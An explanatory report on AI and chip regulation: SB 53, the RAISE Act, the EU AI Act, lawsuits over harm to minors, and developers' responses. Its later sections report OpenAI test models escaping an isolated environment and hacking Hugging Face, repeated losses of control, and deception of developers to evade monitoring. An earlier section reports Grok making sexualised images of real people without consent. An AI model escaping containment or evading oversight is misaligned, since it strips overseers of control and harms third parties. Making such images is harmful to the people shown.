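Some members of Congress want a way to check whether chips have been smuggled. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips be equipped with location verification before export. Exporters would have to report chips that had gone to the wrong place or user or been tampered with. The bill would create a duty to build a safeguard into the product, which the export thresholds do not.

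One method of checking a chip's location measures how long a message takes to travel. A trusted server messages the chip, which sends back a reply signed with a secret key that no other chip has. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip in Beijing, 4,500 kilometres from a server in Singapore, would need at least 45 milliseconds for the round trip. If a reply over fibre takes only 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow reply proves less, because the network may just be busy. If a chip stops replying, the authorities learn only that it might be missing.

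Nvidia has developed software that can do this, but customers choose whether to install it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that data centre operators would be able to use it to monitor their chips, including their approximate location. This could help an honest operator find missing equipment or satisfy an auditor. But the law's sponsors are mainly worried about customers who don't cooperate, and a smuggler wouldn't install the software.

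Nvidia opposes building in controls that customers can't refuse. David Reber (2025), the company's chief security officer, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that a hidden way to disable chips would give hackers a target and damage trust in American technology. That is a strong objection to a kill switch, but verifying a chip's location doesn't require one. The bill also orders a study of further security mechanisms, which gives its opponents more reason to worry because it could lead to stronger controls later.

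Chip makers risk losing sales even without a kill switch. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20, and mentioned American calls for location tracking. The proposal to require tracking was enough to give the Chinese government an argument against buying the chip. A law would put American chip makers under the same duty, but it wouldn't bind Chinese ones such as Huawei, which could advertise chips without American tracking.

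On 3 December 2026 Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls for its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). If lawmakers require location checks, they will have to decide who keeps the keys and what happens when a chip doesn't reply. The checks would also rely on digital signatures, which didn't protect Nvidia's mining limiter from the company's own mistake.

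## Laws and lawsuits on AI models, and what developers did

Unlike the speed of a chip, the danger of an AI model has no agreed measure, which may be why lawmakers have rarely set limits on what a model may be able to do. California, New York and the European Union instead require large developers to write down how they manage serious risks and to do what they wrote. The EU has also banned one function, making sexual images of real people without their consent. People who suffer harm, or states acting for them, can also sue a developer under laws much older than AI.

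### A duty to write a safety policy and follow it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts its main duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

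The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its weights. The law doesn't prescribe the answers, so a company could comply with either a demanding threshold or a lax one.

SB 53 adds checks that most voluntary policies lack. A large developer must summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It can't punish the employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation.

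New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk describes the duty as a requirement to implement, publish and adhere to a framework. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so New York could tighten the details without another legislative vote.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and secure their models. Most leading developers signed a code of practice that sets out one way to comply. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act.

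| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations, with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers above the same revenue | Developers of models with systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ calculations |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later |
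| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is higher |

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty is $1 million (0.005% of revenue) in California and $600 million (3%) in Europe. California has therefore made *L* very small in the earlier rule for when a company keeps a safeguard. The company also risks bad publicity and a court case, which may worry it more than the fine.

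### Compliance documents

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and kept it separate from its voluntary safety policy. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. It told Fortune that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the new document explains how its practices fit particular regulations.

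The laws clearly led developers to write these documents, whose purpose is compliance. But the laws weren't why developers first adopted safety policies. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice. SB 53 made it illegal for a company to ignore its own framework.

It is harder to tell whether the law prompted Anthropic's new Risk Reports. GovAI noted that they contain roughly the information that SB 53 and the European code require. Anthropic may have wanted to publish such reports anyway, or it may have chosen to publish some of what it had to prepare for regulators.

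Requiring developers to follow their own policies can also encourage them to write vague ones. If one developer promises outside tests of every model, another promises them "where appropriate", and both skip a test, only the first has clearly broken its own rules. A company's lawyers will therefore have good reason to keep ambitious promises out of the legally enforceable document, which is easier when the company has two separate documents.

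Zhu found that when Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy in February 2026, it moved its commitments on security audits to a compliance document. Zhu's count groups moved commitments with weakened ones, but a commitment may become stronger when it moves into a document the company must obey by law.

Outsiders can't easily track changes to these documents. Anthropic's compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions up to July 2026, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

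### Accusations that OpenAI broke its own rules

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, first accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 in February 2026, over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the accusation, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

The group's September accusation is easier to check. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to assess each new model's risk of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to place the model in one of three tiers for each risk. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

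OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks. But the Midas Project pointed out that this older framework has no assessment for loss of control, and agents out of OpenAI's control had hacked another company in July.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, or may read its own framework differently. A court could settle the question, but only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that under the law, "it's totally up to [companies] to choose what the rules are." If the state doesn't enforce the rules a company chose for itself, the legal duty adds little to the voluntary promise.

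### Weakening a policy legally

Under SB 53, a developer can still weaken its safety policy without anyone's approval. If the change is material, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The European code requires more of developers, who must give the EU's AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the policy changed.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Companies' accounts of their revisions also didn't become noticeably more complete after the law took effect. Zhu found that companies failed to fully disclose 60% of the changes in three revisions completed before 2026 and 67% in five completed afterwards, though eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect.

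Zhu suggests requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. That would make it much harder to weaken a commitment quietly. Developers could still do so openly, and perhaps a disclosure law should allow that, because a company that can never relax a promise will make fewer of them.

### The hack that SB 53 didn't cover

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People who want AI laws worry about this kind of event, yet SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily.

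The law's definition of an incident explains the gap. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal controls.

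OpenAI had already been embarrassed and had begun rewriting its safety rules, so a law would mostly put the same burden on its competitors. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar breakouts within days. OpenAI's self-interest doesn't make the proposal a bad one, and it fits the prisoner's dilemma described earlier.

### Grok and sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would edit a photograph of a real woman to show her in a bikini or underwear and post the result publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 Grok images that the chatbot had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group didn't examine users' prompts, so it couldn't say how many images showed real people who hadn't consented.

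Governments and X responded within weeks:

| January 2026 | Governments and regulators | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | India gives X 72 hours to act | |
| 9 | | X limits Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 | The UK regulator Ofcom opens an investigation | |
| 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation | X says it has stopped Grok's account on the network from editing real people into revealing clothes, for all users |
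| 26 | The European Commission opens an investigation | |

The British government objected that the first restriction merely turned the feature into a premium service. The restriction probably reduced the number of images and gave X payment details for whoever made them, but paying users could still make the same images.

The restrictions of 14 January were stronger but incomplete. Later that month, Reuters reporters uploaded photos of themselves and colleagues and asked Grok for sexualised versions, often telling it that the person hadn't consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. Grok's public account on X had largely stopped producing such images, so the restrictions worked best where the results were public. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same or similar requests.

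Public anger alone might have led xAI to act without the threat of legal action, and the first restriction came before most of the investigations. But X also announced on 14 January that it would block users from generating images of real people in underwear or similar clothing in places where this was illegal. This suggests that legal risk influenced the decision, because a company worried mainly about the women in the pictures would have had no reason to limit the block to those places.

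The ban on editing photos, by contrast, applied worldwide, so regulators in a few countries probably helped people elsewhere too, at least on X's public pages. Most of the investigations relied on existing laws about online platforms or illegal images, since few places had a law aimed at the AI tool itself.

### The EU's ban on nudification apps

The EU banned nudification tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, by amending the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's announcement that month.

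Unlike SB 53, a ban like this doesn't let the vendor choose its own standard. But lawmakers still have to decide how to treat general image tools, which can produce a nude of a real person even if nobody designed them to. The European Parliament's version of the ban, put forward in March 2026, exempted systems with effective safety measures against such images. Under that approach, a general tool is legal if its refusals work, so regulators need to test them, as the Reuters reporters did.

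The ban affects careful vendors very little, because their models already refuse these requests. It matters most for vendors that had chosen not to refuse, and for small companies whose whole business is making fake nudes. These small companies have no reputation to protect, so they were never likely to adopt safeguards voluntarily. Some will move abroad or hide their owners, and people can still run altered open-weight models at home. But the ban can give authorities a basis for acting against the apps that ordinary teenagers are most likely to find. By 5 December it had been in force for only three days, too short to know how well it works.

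### Lawsuits over harm to minors

Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, announced its first protections for teenagers when no AI law required them. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. The company announced new safety measures the same day. More families sued that December, and within days the company announced a separate model for teenagers.

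OpenAI's parental controls followed a similar sequence. The two companies' main steps, and the events around them, were:

| Date | Lawsuit or official action | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces pop-ups pointing users to a suicide helpline |
| December 2024 | Texas families sue Character.AI | It announces a teen model and plans parental controls |
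| March 2025 | | Character.AI introduces weekly activity reports for parents |
| August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, 16, sue OpenAI over his suicide | |
| September 2025 | California and Delaware's attorneys general press OpenAI on child safety | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
| October–November 2025 | | Character.AI announces, then introduces, a ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, with age checks |
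| January 2026 | | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages in ChatGPT |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | |

OpenAI promised parental controls on the day the Raine family sued and introduced them about five weeks later. Parents could link their account to their teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable, turn off some features and receive an alert if the system detected signs of serious distress. The lawsuit almost certainly affected the timing, but OpenAI was already working on the general problem. Three weeks before the suit, it had introduced break reminders and said it was improving how ChatGPT responded to distress.

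California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was examining OpenAI's plan to restructure while he raised concerns about children, according to The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. Because he could delay the restructuring, he had more influence over the company than the child safety complaints alone would have given him. Later that September, Bonta said he was "encouraged" by his talk with Altman and by the steps the company had taken (Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025)).

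Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors is the most drastic of these changes, because it removed the main product from a whole group of customers. When the company announced the ban, it mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. By then it also faced several lawsuits, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and a new California law on companion chatbots, due to take effect in January 2026. The day before the announcement, two senators had introduced a bill to bar such chatbots for minors. It is unclear which of these pressures was decisive, but it seems very unlikely that the company would have given up these users if it had faced none of them.

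A lawsuit can raise the expected cost of dropping or lacking a safeguard before any court rules on the harm. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's case proceed, which made a large payout more plausible. Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others. Because the cases settled, no jury decided which safeguards would have been good enough, so other developers know they may have to pay but still don't know which safeguards they need.

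The resulting controls have gaps. OpenAI's parental controls work only if the teenager agrees to link accounts, and the teenager can later unlink them, though OpenAI notifies the parent. The parents who most need to know may never set up the controls. OpenAI also estimates users' ages, partly from how they use the service. These estimates can protect teenagers whose parents do nothing, but they misjudge some adults, who must then prove their age.

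These changes applied well beyond the places where families had sued. OpenAI offered parental controls to ChatGPT users generally, and began estimating users' ages in most countries before it did so in the EU. Running one version of a chatbot is cheaper than running a separate one for each state, and refusing to protect children in states that hadn't sued would have been hard to defend.

### States as plaintiffs

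On 1 June 2026, Florida announced what it called the first lawsuit by a US state against OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to children while hiding serious risks. Florida is also trying to hold Altman personally liable.

Florida alleged in its complaint that minors had become addicted to a tool that collected their data "with no parental oversight" (Florida Attorney General). OpenAI had introduced parental controls eight months earlier, after another lawsuit, but they didn't prevent Florida from suing. Either Florida exaggerated, or it considered the controls too weak or too little used to count as oversight.

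The possible penalties may explain why developers take these suits seriously. PPC Land (2026) reported that Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation under ten separate claims. If a court counted 100,000 affected users as one violation each, the total would be $1 billion, a thousand times SB 53's maximum for a single violation. Courts rarely award the maximum a state seeks, but a general consumer law can expose an AI company to much larger penalties than a law written specifically for AI.

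### California's suit over the Hugging Face hack

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July Hugging Face hack. The state wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI already faced suits from at least eight other states over ChatGPT's alleged harm to children and adults.

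The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The cited laws are broad enough for the state to argue that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and created a danger to the public, regardless of what SB 53 requires companies to report.

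California's central allegation is that, while experimenting with and training models, OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes the safeguards it puts on the models it releases. Testers may need to do this, since they can't measure how good a model is at hacking if it refuses to try. The isolated environment then has to prevent the harm that refusals would have prevented. The state also alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

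The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information. No court has ruled on the state's allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the hack.

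The lawsuit can't have caused those improvements, because OpenAI made them before November. The hack was reason enough to act, and the attorney general's investigation may have added to the pressure. If Bonta wins the suit, a court could order OpenAI to keep particular safeguards during testing, and the company could no longer withdraw them by editing a policy. An order would bind only OpenAI, though its rivals would probably study it closely.

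### Mandates can disappear too

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The legal duty lasted less than 15 months, about half as long as Anthropic's voluntary promise to pause.

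Government testing continued after the order ended. OpenAI and Anthropic had separately agreed in August 2024 to let a government institute examine their models, and both kept working with it after Trump returned to office. The two companies apparently saw some benefit in the tests whether or not an order required reports, but a less willing developer no longer had to report anything.

Legislators can also postpone a law they have already passed. The EU AI Act's detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose staff, were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, The National Law Review reported in July 2026. One reason was that the technical standards companies needed for compliance weren't ready.

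Delay can be fairer than enforcing rules that nobody knows how to follow. But it also rewards companies that did nothing and hoped for an extension, while those that prepared on time spent money sooner than they had to. If companies expect further delays, fewer will prepare for the new dates. The law that postponed these rules also added the nudification ban to the AI Act.

American states softened their AI laws before the laws took effect. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to be able to shut down their models. Its successor, SB 53, was narrower and less strict, and lawmakers weakened it further. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and kept assessments of models used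 internally confidential. The narrower definition of an incident may partly explain why the Hugging Face hack fell outside the law.

New York went through a similar process. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and said legislators had agreed to change it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended version cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million and each later one $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The amendments also added requirements on disclosing a developer's ownership (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

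Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*), and New York's amendments show that following California can lead a state to weaken a stricter law as well as to pass a new one. Matching laws cost developers less to follow, but the benefit to the public depends on whether California set its requirements at the right level.

The federal government may try to override these state laws. On 11 December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration would need to persuade a court or Congress. SB 53 doesn't apply where it conflicts with federal law, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's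 contract with a federal agency. The federal government could therefore use contracts to exempt some developers from some of the law's requirements.
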